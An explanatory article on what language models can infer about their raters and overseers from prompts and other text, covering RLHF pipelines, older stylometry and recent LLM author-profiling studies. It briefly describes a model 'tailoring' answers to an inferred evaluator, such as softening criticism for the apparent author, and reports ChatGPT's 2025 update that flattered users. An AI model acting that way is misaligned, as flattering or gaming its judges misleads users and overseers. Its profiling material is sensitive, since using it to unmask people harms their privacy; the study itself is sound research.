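# What Language Models Can Infer About Their Raters and Overseers From Text Alone

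## What do language models see of the people who rate and oversee them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers then refine these models using human judgments. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, score or compare a model's answers. Overseers, including the model's developers and the people who write its instructions, direct, test or check it. Both groups write as they work, and the model receives some of this text directly. Writing contains clues to its author's age, profession and opinions, and sometimes has a recognizable voice, so a model may be able to infer something about the person who will judge its answer. How much it can infer depends first on which texts it receives and when.

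### From a choice to a trained model

Take one worker in the data collection that the AI company Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The worker types a question into a chat window and gets two answers. One looks more helpful and honest, so the worker picks it, the conversation continues from that answer, and the worker types a follow-up. A typical conversation yields about four such choices. (In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.)

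The choice does not act on the language model directly. Developers first collect many thousands of choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a rater would score an answer. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and broke every ranking into pairs. Their reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the model until the gap between two answers' numbers matches the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

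P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers get the same number, the predicted chance is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. OpenAI described much the same process for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with several reward signals instead of one. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

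Ouyang and colleagues' reward model reads the prompt and the answer and nothing else. It has no field for the rater's age, country or politics. If such things affect the ratings, the reward model can pick up the effect only where the text hints at them, and otherwise it learns an average over everybody. (If different kinds of rater like different answers, training could in principle reward a language model for telling them apart.)

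Raters' inconsistency also limits how much a model can learn about their taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers side by side on a five-point scale and could add a written note. Ten of them repeated their judgments three days later. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time, not far above a coin toss, when they had called it slightly better.

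### Who writes the prompts that raters score

In Anthropic's set-up, the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, so anything the prompt reveals about its writer is information about the rater. Meta likewise told its annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) to write a prompt and then choose between two answers, and it kept a similar process for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Ordinary users who click a thumb under an answer are also rating a response to their own prompt. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company then stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID, and may train on it. Detaching the ID removes the user's email address but leaves the text they wrote.

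In OpenAI's 2022 project, by contrast, most prompts came from customers who typed into a test page on OpenAI's site, while contractors rated the answers. The contractors also wrote prompts for the first models, because customers were not yet sending many instructions. In the reinforcement learning stage, every prompt came from a customer, and the reward model that scored the answers was trained on the contractors' preferences. Guessing a customer's age from a message would therefore have given a language model no information about the age of its raters. The guess might still have helped it score well, because OpenAI asked the contractors to work out what the customer had wanted and to rate accordingly.

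The prompt writers and the raters are also different people in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset. Its prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat, two existing collections of chatbot conversations, and three to five independent annotators rated each pair of answers.

Some projects mix the two arrangements within a single conversation. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the raters wrote the others and all later prompts. In conversations that opened with a supplied prompt, the model could learn about the rater only from the rater's later messages.

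Little is known about how the leading companies divide the work today. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practice, found no information on the number or demographics of Llama 2's annotators, and only a vague remark on how Meta selected prompts for Llama 4. The crowd-worker section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three kinds of work (choosing between answers, safety evaluation and adversarial testing), but not how many people do it or who writes the prompts. The detailed records come from older models and public datasets, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how any current model was trained.

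### Where the evaluators' text goes

Prompts are only one of a model's sources of information about its evaluators, meaning raters, overseers and anything else that assigns a score.

| Text | Does the model read it before answering? | Other ways it can affect the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the rater wrote | Yes | The conversation may become training data |
| Follow-up messages | Yes, from the second answer on | The same |
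| Written critiques | Normally no | They can train models that criticize or edit answers |
| Scoring rubrics | Normally no | The model trains on the resulting scores |
| System prompts | Yes | Developers can also train models to obey them |
| Testers' conversations | Yes, during the test | Some may become training data |
| Published guidelines | Not necessarily | The model may train on the text and on material derived from it |
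| Rating clicks | No | The model trains on their effects |
| Raters' demographic forms, messages between raters and staff | No | Normally none: the model never sees them |

Follow-up messages come with evidence of the rater's earlier choices. In the Anthropic interface, each conversation continued from the answer the worker picked, so by the third message the model's input included the worker's two earlier messages and the two answers they had picked, but not the answers they had rejected.

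Critiques can reveal a good deal about the raters who write them. Raters in the dataset from Zhang and colleagues explained 44% of their choices, and one praised an answer for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which sounds like a parent or a teacher. But the rater writes the critique after the answer exists, so it can't influence that answer. Editing models are an exception. *HelpSteer3* (2025) used annotators' feedback to train one model that comments on answers and another that reads a comment before revising an answer. Published critiques could also become training text for later models. Zhang and colleagues put their dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists datasets from that site among its sources, although nothing shows that these particular critiques were used to train a later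 model.

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum, so an answer that meets a criterion of weight 3 and misses one of weight 1 earns 3 points out of 4. The grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, reads the rubric, but the model in training usually does not. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) deliberately hid both the rubric and the source passage that the grader used for checking from the model in training.

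A model that never sees the rubric can still learn something about the person who wrote it. In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025), the same annotator wrote both the prompt and its rubric of up to 20 criteria. The model in training answers from the prompt alone, but that prompt is a sample of the rubric writer's prose. The criteria also affect the model through the scores. When *Autorubric* (2026) used part of this material as a training reward, the mean score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and answers became a third shorter.

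Often no human writes the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, because rubrics from human annotators were scarce in medicine and science. Guidelines for human raters can also be given to models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its judge models nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators. In both cases the grader sees the text, though the model being graded may still guess what an unseen grader will reward.

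System prompts are standing instructions that a developer or business places before the conversation. The model reads them every time, so changes to them take effect quickly. When the April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage, before it had finished restoring the older model.

Language models see testers through the messages those testers write. OpenAI's in-house experts spend long sessions chatting with each new model before launch, and teams inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. Text from testing and internal use may also be used in training. Anthropic may train on data derived from its employees' use of internal models, and OpenAI's business customers can choose to share their evaluation data, which may then inform training.

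OpenAI's published Model Spec, which the company explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 at several stages of training, and Claude uses that text to write practice conversations and rank possible answers. A model trained this way has good information about what its overseers want as an institution but learns much less about individual overseers.

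### What a single message gives away

Here is an invented example of a message a rater might type: "hiya, my year 9s have a mock on thursday and half of them still cant do simultaneous equations. can you do me ten, answers at the bottom? no apples and oranges pls, theyre sick of it x"

A reader can draw conclusions from it at three levels:

- **A group trait.** The author probably teaches mathematics at a secondary school in England or Wales, where pupils in year 9 are 13 or 14 years old.
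- **A preference or belief.** The author wants something short and usable and is tired of stock word problems. The message holds next to nothing on politics or religion, and a guess about those would have to lean on what teachers tend to think.
- **An individual identity.** Nothing here names the author. A model could do so only if it knew other writing by the same person, or if further details narrowed the field to one teacher.

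These guesses rest on two kinds of evidence. Content cues are things the author mentions, such as the pupils, the mock exam and the equations. Style cues come from how the author writes, such as the "hiya", the missing capitals and apostrophes, and the "x" for a kiss at the end. The message would still suggest that the author is a teacher if somebody rewrote it in formal English. If somebody changed the school to an office but kept the style, the "x" would still suggest a British writer. The two kinds can overlap, since "year 9s" is both a fact about the author's job and British usage.

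The invented message contains no name, address or number for the usual privacy filters to catch. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personally identifiable information out of their training prompts, and OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* to take steps to reduce personal information in its training data.

### How to read an accuracy figure

A model's accuracy means little without a baseline, the score it would get by guessing without reading the text. The reward models from Ouyang and colleagues predicted their own raters' choices 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If nine in ten raters in some pool live in the United States, a model that names the right country 90% of the time does no better than always guessing the United States. Baselines for identifying individual raters are lower, but uneven workloads can raise them. Anthropic's 2022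 dataset had 115 raters, so a random pick would be right less than 1% of the time. But about 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, so always naming the busiest rater would be right at least 4% of the time.

Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is how often the truth is among its first three guesses. If the teacher lives in Leeds and the model answers "Manchester, Leeds, London", the answer counts as correct only for top-3 accuracy. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches its results. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about seven times in ten.

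### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose a model does attribute the invented message to a teacher in England. Evidence about one of the three questions below does not settle the other two.

To test whether a model can infer a trait of a rater or overseer, researchers ask it directly and check the guess. A correct guess doesn't show whether the model makes the inference unprompted while doing another task, such as solving equations. To test that, researchers have to look for traces of the guess in the model's reasoning, internal activity or answer. To test whether the model acts on the inference, they need to change the cue to the trait, keep the request the same and compare the answers.

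Even a clear difference between the answers can be harmless if the task calls for it, as when the teacher asks for equations at the right level for 13-year-olds. Tailoring here means changing an answer to suit the inferred evaluator in a way the task does not call for. For example, a model might soften its verdict on a weak lesson plan because the person asking sounds like the teacher who wrote it.

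## How were age, gender and personality predicted from writing before language models?

Researchers were predicting writers' traits from their text long before chatbots existed, mostly by counting words. This work addresses only one of the three questions above, whether a trait can be inferred at all, and each program could predict only the traits it was trained on. But it also shows which parts of a text are informative, how much text a prediction needs, and how easily a program that scores well on text from one website can score badly on text from another.

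### From word counts to a guess

Researchers first collect texts whose authors' traits they know, such as blog posts by people who gave their age. They then turn each text into numbers by counting some of its features. They may count function words, such as "the", "of" and "upon", which writers use whatever the subject. They may also count letter sequences, which pick up spelling, word endings and slang, or categories of words, such as family words and swear words. Next they train a classifier, a program that learns how much weight to give each count when telling one group from another. They test it on authors who were not in the training data, because a classifier with thousands of counts and few authors can score well on its training data by memorizing the authors.

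Single words are weak evidence, but they add up. Take an invented text of 1,000 words whose author is either under 25 or over 40, with even odds at the start:

| Word | Uses per 1,000 words, under 25 | Uses per 1,000 words, over 40 | Uses in this text | Factor in favour of under 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 40 | 34 | 40 | 1.65 |
| so | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1.80 |
| we | 6 | 8 | 6 | 1.32 |
| the | 40 | 46 | 42 | 1.14 |
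| of | 18 | 22 | 21 | 0.81 |

The factor in the last column is the chance of seeing that count from a younger author divided by the chance of seeing it from an older one. If younger authors use a word a times per 1,000 words, older authors use it b times and the text contains it n times, then (assuming that uses fall at random at a steady rate)

factor = (a / b)^n × e^(b − a)

No single word in the table shifts the odds even to 2 to 1, and "of" lowers the odds that the author is under 25. But multiplied together, the five factors give odds of about 3.6 to 1, or a 78% chance that the author is under 25. With the same word rates, a text twice as long would give odds of 13 to 1, while a text of 37 words, the length of the maths teacher's message in the previous section, would give about 1.05 to 1. In a message that short, nearly all the evidence has to come from distinctive cues like "year 9s".

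The multiplication also treats the words as independent, which they aren't quite. If people who write "I" a lot also tend to write "the" less, the method counts some evidence twice and ends up too confident.

### Hamilton or Madison?

The best-known early use of this arithmetic was to identify an author rather than profile one. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays, the Federalist Papers, to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians long disagreed over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. Cruder measures of style, such as average sentence length, did not help, because Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. But *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) found that Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per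 six thousand.

They avoided words like "war", because an essay on the army will contain it whoever the author is. A smaller analysis in the same paper scored essays on 20 words, including some of this kind. On the essays used to choose and weight the words, the two men's average scores were 6.9 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) apart. On fresh essays the gap shrank to 4.5. "Upon" separated the men as well as before, but the more meaningful words, such as "vigor" and "destruction", lost most of their power to do so.

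The main analysis used 30 words and attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. The weakest attribution was No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after Mosteller and Wallace lowered them to correct for the method's known overconfidence. To their surprise, common function words contributed more to the attributions than rare telltale words. They still warned against taking the largest odds literally, because the calculation left out possibilities such as Madison heavily revising a draft by Hamilton.

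The conditions for identifying the author were nearly ideal, with two candidates, roughly 100,000 words of known writing from each, and disputed essays of 1,100 to 3,000 words. Profiling is harder in one respect, because women under 25, unlike a single author such as Madison, have no common style and differ from other people only slightly on average.

### Competitions and Facebook

PAN, a series of competitions in analysing texts and their authors, let research teams test profiling software on the same data. In the first profiling contest, PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), the software had to predict an author's gender and which of three age groups they belonged to. The best system got both right for 38.9% of the English material, against a baseline of 16.5%.

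Scores were far higher two years later. *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015* (Rangel, Celli and colleagues, 2015) reports on 22 teams that profiled Twitter users, mostly with combinations of the counts described above. The best English results were 85.9% for gender and 83.8% for four age groups, compared with 50% and 41% for always guessing the most common group. One system got both right for 72.5% of users. But the English test had only 142 users, so chance alone could move the gender score by about six points either way. The Dutch test had 32, and one team predicted their agreeableness with no error, which is hard to attribute to skill at inferring personality.

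Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure. The others are extraversion (being outgoing and talkative), conscientiousness (self-control and thoroughness), neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) and openness (imagination and intellectual curiosity). Questionnaires score each person on a scale for each trait, and most people fall somewhere between extravert and introvert.

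The largest of these studies, *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), analysed 15.4 million Facebook status updates by about 75,000 volunteers who had taken a Big Five questionnaire. The researchers trained models on three quarters of the volunteers and tested them on the rest. They compared predictions based on a standard set of 64 word categories, which psychologists had compiled by hand, with predictions based on the words, short phrases and clusters of related words found in the updates.

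| Trait | Hand-made categories | Words, phrases and clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (share correct) | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| Age (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Openness (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion (correlation) | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness (correlation) | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness (correlation) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Neuroticism (correlation) | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Since 62% of the volunteers were women, always guessing "woman" would have scored 62% on gender. Many of the telling words are unsurprising. Extraverts wrote "party" more often and introverts "computer", and teenagers wrote about homework. Neurotic people were unusually fond of the phrase "sick of". (The invented teacher wrote that the pupils were "sick of" apples and oranges, and a phrase counter would log that as a small sign of neuroticism in the teacher.)

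### What a correlation says about one person

The correlations here run from 0, when the predictions are unrelated to the truth, to 1, when they track it perfectly. The volunteers' ages had a standard deviation of nine years, so a correlation of 0.84 cuts the typical error to about five years. That is enough to tell most teenagers from most parents.

The personality correlations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.4, allow only rough predictions about individuals. For extraversion, a correlation of 0.38 means that the predictions account for 14% of the variation between people (0.38 squared) and reduce the typical error by less than a tenth. If scores follow a bell curve, a person whom the program places in the more extraverted half belongs there about 62% of the time. Someone whose predicted score is one standard deviation above the average prediction could easily have a true score anywhere from the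 29th to the 90th percentile.

These predictions are useful for large groups. An advertiser who picks 10,000 people by predicted extraversion will get a noticeably more outgoing audience than one who picks at random. For a single rater, the prediction is only slightly better than chance. Even that accuracy required a lot of text, since every volunteer had written at least 1,000 words and the average was 4,129.

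Some researchers have reported higher accuracy by excluding people with middling scores and classifying the rest as high or low. Schwartz and colleagues point out that nobody can use such a classifier directly on strangers, because they would first have to know which strangers have middling scores.

### Moving to another platform

All of these tests drew their training and test texts from the same source. In 2016 the PAN organizers instead had teams train their systems on Twitter and tested them on other kinds of writing. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best system got gender right 55.8% of the time on English social media posts. Random guesses scored 54.0% on the same authors, and most systems did worse than that. The best age score beat guessing by somewhat more, at 38.8% over five age groups, compared with 29%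 for always choosing the most common group.

Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, looked for the reason. They trained seven classifiers on each of two well-known English datasets, one of online conversations and one of blogs. The best was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained further for this task. When tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, it got gender right 64% of the time for conversations and 79% for blogs. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, the scores fell to 55% and 69%. For age, which was divided into three groups, they fell from 65% and 76% to 37% and 38%, about the same as always guessing the most common group.

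The cues to gender differed between datasets. Of the grammatical features that Chen and colleagues measured, only auxiliary verbs and named entities were significantly related to gender in both English datasets. Adjectives were associated with women in the English conversations and with men in the Spanish ones, so a classifier that had learned to count adjectives in one language would have been wrong in the other.

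### Traits, topics or stereotypes?

Topic also caused errors. In the conversations, RoBERTa tended to label men who wrote about shoes and handbags as women, and women who wrote about games as men. The main objection to this line of work is that a classifier may learn what a group tends to write about on one website, and nothing about how its members write. Its guesses can still be right for most people on that site, but they go wrong for anyone unusual for their group, and when people don't choose their own topics, as when a company gives raters its prompts.

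Newer methods have the same problem. Many classifiers now use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. According to the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a change of topic changed these numbers more than a change of style did in nine of twelve models tested on French, and the pattern was even clearer in English.

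Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, tried simple classifiers on embeddings of more than a million Reddit comments. The commenters had stated their own gender, age, country or type on the Myers-Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into either/or categories such as introvert and extravert. The study measured success by macro-F1, which averages a classifier's performance across groups so that small groups count as much as large ones. It reported the gain over always guessing the most common group. The gain was largest for gender, at 0.254. It was 0.242 for being under 25 and between 0.204 and 0.226 for the four Myers-Briggs traits.

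Those gains look bigger than they are. With two groups of equal size, always guessing the same group gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, while tossing a coin gives about 0.5. A gain of 0.254 over the first would mean a score of about 0.59, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The researchers had also picked out the most promising communities beforehand, and they don't describe restricting each author's comments to either the training or the test data, so some of the success may come from recognizing prolific commenters. Even a weak signal in single comments is relevant to raters, though, because their messages are often no longer than that. Some of the signal came from people stating their gender outright, as when members of communities about money wrote things like "I'm a single male". Yet gender was hard to predict in communities about feminism, despite the obvious link between the topic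 and the trait.

A cleaner test holds the topic fixed. For *(Male, Bachelor) and (Female, Ph.D) have different connotations* (2019), people of different genders, ages and levels of education wrote parallel texts with the same content. Gender was easier to predict from these than age or education, and the choice of words was a useful cue while sentence structure was not. van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues (2018), in *Bleaching Text*, removed the words altogether and kept only abstract features of them. Gender predictions based on these features carried over to other languages better than predictions based on words, and about as well as human guesses did. So some signal does survive without the topic, at least for gender. (Something similar holds for naming individuals, where *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that a full text helps a model more than its topic alone.)

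Varied training data also helps. *Authorship identification under domain shift* reviews experiments in which classifiers trained to identify authors did better on a new topic if their training text covered several topics instead of one, even when the amount of text was the same. Chen and colleagues left open whether language models are less brittle than the classifiers they tested, but the models may well be, because they train on text from a vast range of topics and platforms.

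## How accurately do language models infer an author's background, personality and beliefs?

The programs in the previous section had to learn to detect each trait from large numbers of labelled texts. With a language model, anyone can paste in a text and ask how old its author is or where they live, and the answer is often right. Models pick up this skill while learning to write, without anyone training them to profile people.

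### Why predicting words rewards modelling the author

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model goes through a vast amount of text and predicts each word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training software charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and adjusts the model to make such penalties smaller. What comes next depends partly on who is writing, so a good prediction amounts to an average over the kinds of author who might have written the text so far:

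P(next word | text so far) = sum over kinds of author of P(kind | text so far) × P(next word | kind, text so far)

In an invented example, a text begins "Whilst it was raining I put the shopping in the", and British authors write "boot" next 90% of the time, while American authors do so 2% of the time. A model that treats the two nationalities as equally likely gives "boot" a probability of 0.46, and its penalty is 0.78 if that is the next word. A model that has learned that "whilst" is typically British, and is 95% sure the author is British, gives "boot" a probability of 0.86, and its penalty is only 0.16.

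Nobody tells the model where the author comes from. But over billions of predictions, adjustments that help it sort authors by nationality, age, profession or politics lower the penalty, so training tends to keep them. (The sum describes what good prediction amounts to. It doesn't show that the model calculates in these steps, or that it holds a picture of the author in some usable form.)

*Language Models Model Us* (2024), a study posted to the forum LessWrong by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, makes this argument. It cautions that the later training that turns a model into a chatbot probably gives the user a special role, so a model's inferences about the user may differ from its inferences about authors in general. Most of the tests below concern authors in general.

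### From a hook turn to Melbourne

The best-known example of such an inference comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). A forum user complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The researchers put the comment into a fixed prompt asking for the author's traits, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answers that the author comes from Melbourne.

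GPT-4 guessed that the comment's author lived in Melbourne because of the phrase "hook turn", which is a right turn made from the left side of the road to keep clear of the trams in the middle. GPT-4 explained that the manoeuvre is particularly used in Melbourne. The rest of the comment reveals little about the author. The commute suggests an adult with a job, and "intersection" counts slightly against a British author, who would more likely say "junction". A word-counting classifier could have learned to link "hook turn" with Melbourne only if several people in its training data had used the phrase and also said where they lived. GPT-4 didn't need such examples because its training data included descriptions of hook turns.

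(The researchers wrote the comment themselves, modelling it on real ones, to protect the privacy of the people they studied.)

### What the 85% measures

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and had nine models guess up to eight traits for each profile: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 and 66% for the largest. The truth was among GPT-4's first three guesses 95.2% of the time. The researchers had spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand, and they estimate that the models did the same work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed.

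The labels are the study's main weakness, because the researchers did not know the commenters and had to infer their traits from the comments. They labeled 1,184 of a possible 4,160 traits (eight for each of 520 profiles) and kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4's accuracy of about 85% therefore applies only to the quarter of the traits that a careful human reader could already work out, and its accuracy on the rest is unknown. Most of the labels were also easy to infer. The researchers rated nearly three quarters of them 1 or 2 on a difficulty scale of 1 to 5, and they had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details.

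The researchers could see which forum a comment came from, and they needed that to determine 51 of the labels. GPT-4 saw only the text and still got many of those right. The study is good evidence that a model can replace a human profiler, but the 85% accuracy doesn't apply to a random person's comments.

### Checking guesses against what authors say about themselves

*Language Models Model Us* avoids this problem by using people's own answers. It tested GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, on essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OKCupid, with about 300 words per person. The users had also filled in details such as their gender and age. Removing profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%.

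The study scored the model's answers and also used the Brier score to grade the probabilities it gave. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability of each possible answer and the truth (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). If the model puts 90% on "woman" and 10% on "man", it scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 when the author is a woman and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 when the author is a man. For the baseline, each answer's probability is its frequency among all the authors.

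| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education (college or not) | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexuality | 93.0% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
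| Average | 62.5% | 76% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The first three rows are strong results for 300 words. On age, the model was right more often than the baseline, but it was so overconfident that its Brier score was slightly worse. On sexuality, it did badly on both measures. Since 93% of the authors were straight, always answering "straight" would have been 26 points more accurate, so the model must have labelled many straight people gay or bisexual. Recalibration, which adjusts the model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right, made both Brier scores better than the baseline's. The model's answers therefore contained some information about both traits, but its stated probabilities were badly off.

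Dating profiles make profiling easy because people write them about themselves. When the study tested GPT-3.5 on essays that students had written on fixed topics, its accuracy on gender fell from 90% to 80%. The test was meant to rule out that GPT-3.5 had memorized the dating profiles. But the 80% accuracy also bears on the main objection to older classifiers, that they learned what each group likes to write about, because the students did not choose their topics freely.

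### Newer models and teams of agents

The best recent figures come from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li et al., 2026). Its system, AutoProfiler, divides the work between four copies of a language model, each with different instructions. One plans, one fetches the target's posts about ten at a time, one draws inferences from them and rates its confidence, and one reconciles the new inferences with the existing profile. The system recorded one Reddit user's height as 6 feet 5 inches because the user had written in a thread about cars that they doubted they would fit into a Mazda Miata.

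Du and colleagues compared their system with Staab and colleagues' simpler, single-prompt method on SynthPAI, a public test set of 300 invented Reddit-style users. A language model wrote about 500 words of comments for each user, and people then labelled the comments. For comparison, the first column of figures below comes from the real Reddit profiles of 2023.

| Trait | GPT-4, single prompt, real profiles | GPT-4, single prompt, SynthPAI | GPT-5, single prompt, SynthPAI | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
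|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 adds only about two points on average, while putting GPT-5 into AutoProfiler adds about nine. *Language Models Model Us* likewise found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and a newer GPT-4. Among these models, a careful procedure helped more than a newer model did. This matters for raters because a chatbot answering a question about equations has no reason to analyze its user's messages in four roles and several passes. The single-prompt columns are closer to its situation, though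 there too the model was asked to profile the author.

SynthPAI's invented people may also be easier to profile than real ones. Du and colleagues therefore ran AutoProfiler on real people's tweets, after masking names, places and organizations. They checked inferences about academics and PhD students against homepages, and about 90% of GPT-5's were correct. This figure covers only the details that the system included in its profiles, so it doesn't measure how much the system missed. The researchers also warn that GPT-5 may have seen some of the test data in training. With GPT-4, a profile took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents, whereas a person would need roughly an hour.

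GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, since *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* showed that they can name some authors from a single text.

### What people type to chatbots

ChatGPT histories are much more like the prompts that raters write than forum comments or dating profiles are. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the complete histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them and reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age or gender outright, and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024.

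They measured success by weighted F1, a score with a maximum of 1. It penalizes both wrong labels and missed members of each group, and it gives larger groups more weight.

| Trait | Always the most common answer | Classifier trained on text features | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four groups) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model did best on country, settling on the right one for most people within the first 5% of their messages. Some of these inferences were easy because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese. Mentions of local places may also have remained in the text, since the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. The gender score overstates how well the model did. The reported figures imply that it was right for about 76% of people, but always answering "man" would have been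 right for 66%. On age, the model did only slightly better than a conventional classifier.

The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, about half of the Pakistanis, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model took technical topics as a sign that the author was a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of a young person. When it named a country outside the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time. Raters often write about technical subjects in fluent English, and companies recruit them in many countries, so models are likely to make similar errors about them.

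### Personality

Language models were at first about as accurate as older classifiers at inferring personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score people on the Big Five traits from their Facebook updates. The scores correlated with people's own questionnaire results at 0.29 on average, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33 across traits, and on several traits they were more accurate for women and younger people. Classifiers trained for the task had reached 0.31 to 0.42 on Facebook text. GPT-4 was new in needing no such training.

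Results since then vary a great deal. At the low end, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. For the five traits, no correlation exceeded 0.25, and only conscientiousness exceeded 0.15. When the models saw only the first 100 words or so, which is at least as long as a typical message from a rater, most correlations fell below 0.06, effectively zero.

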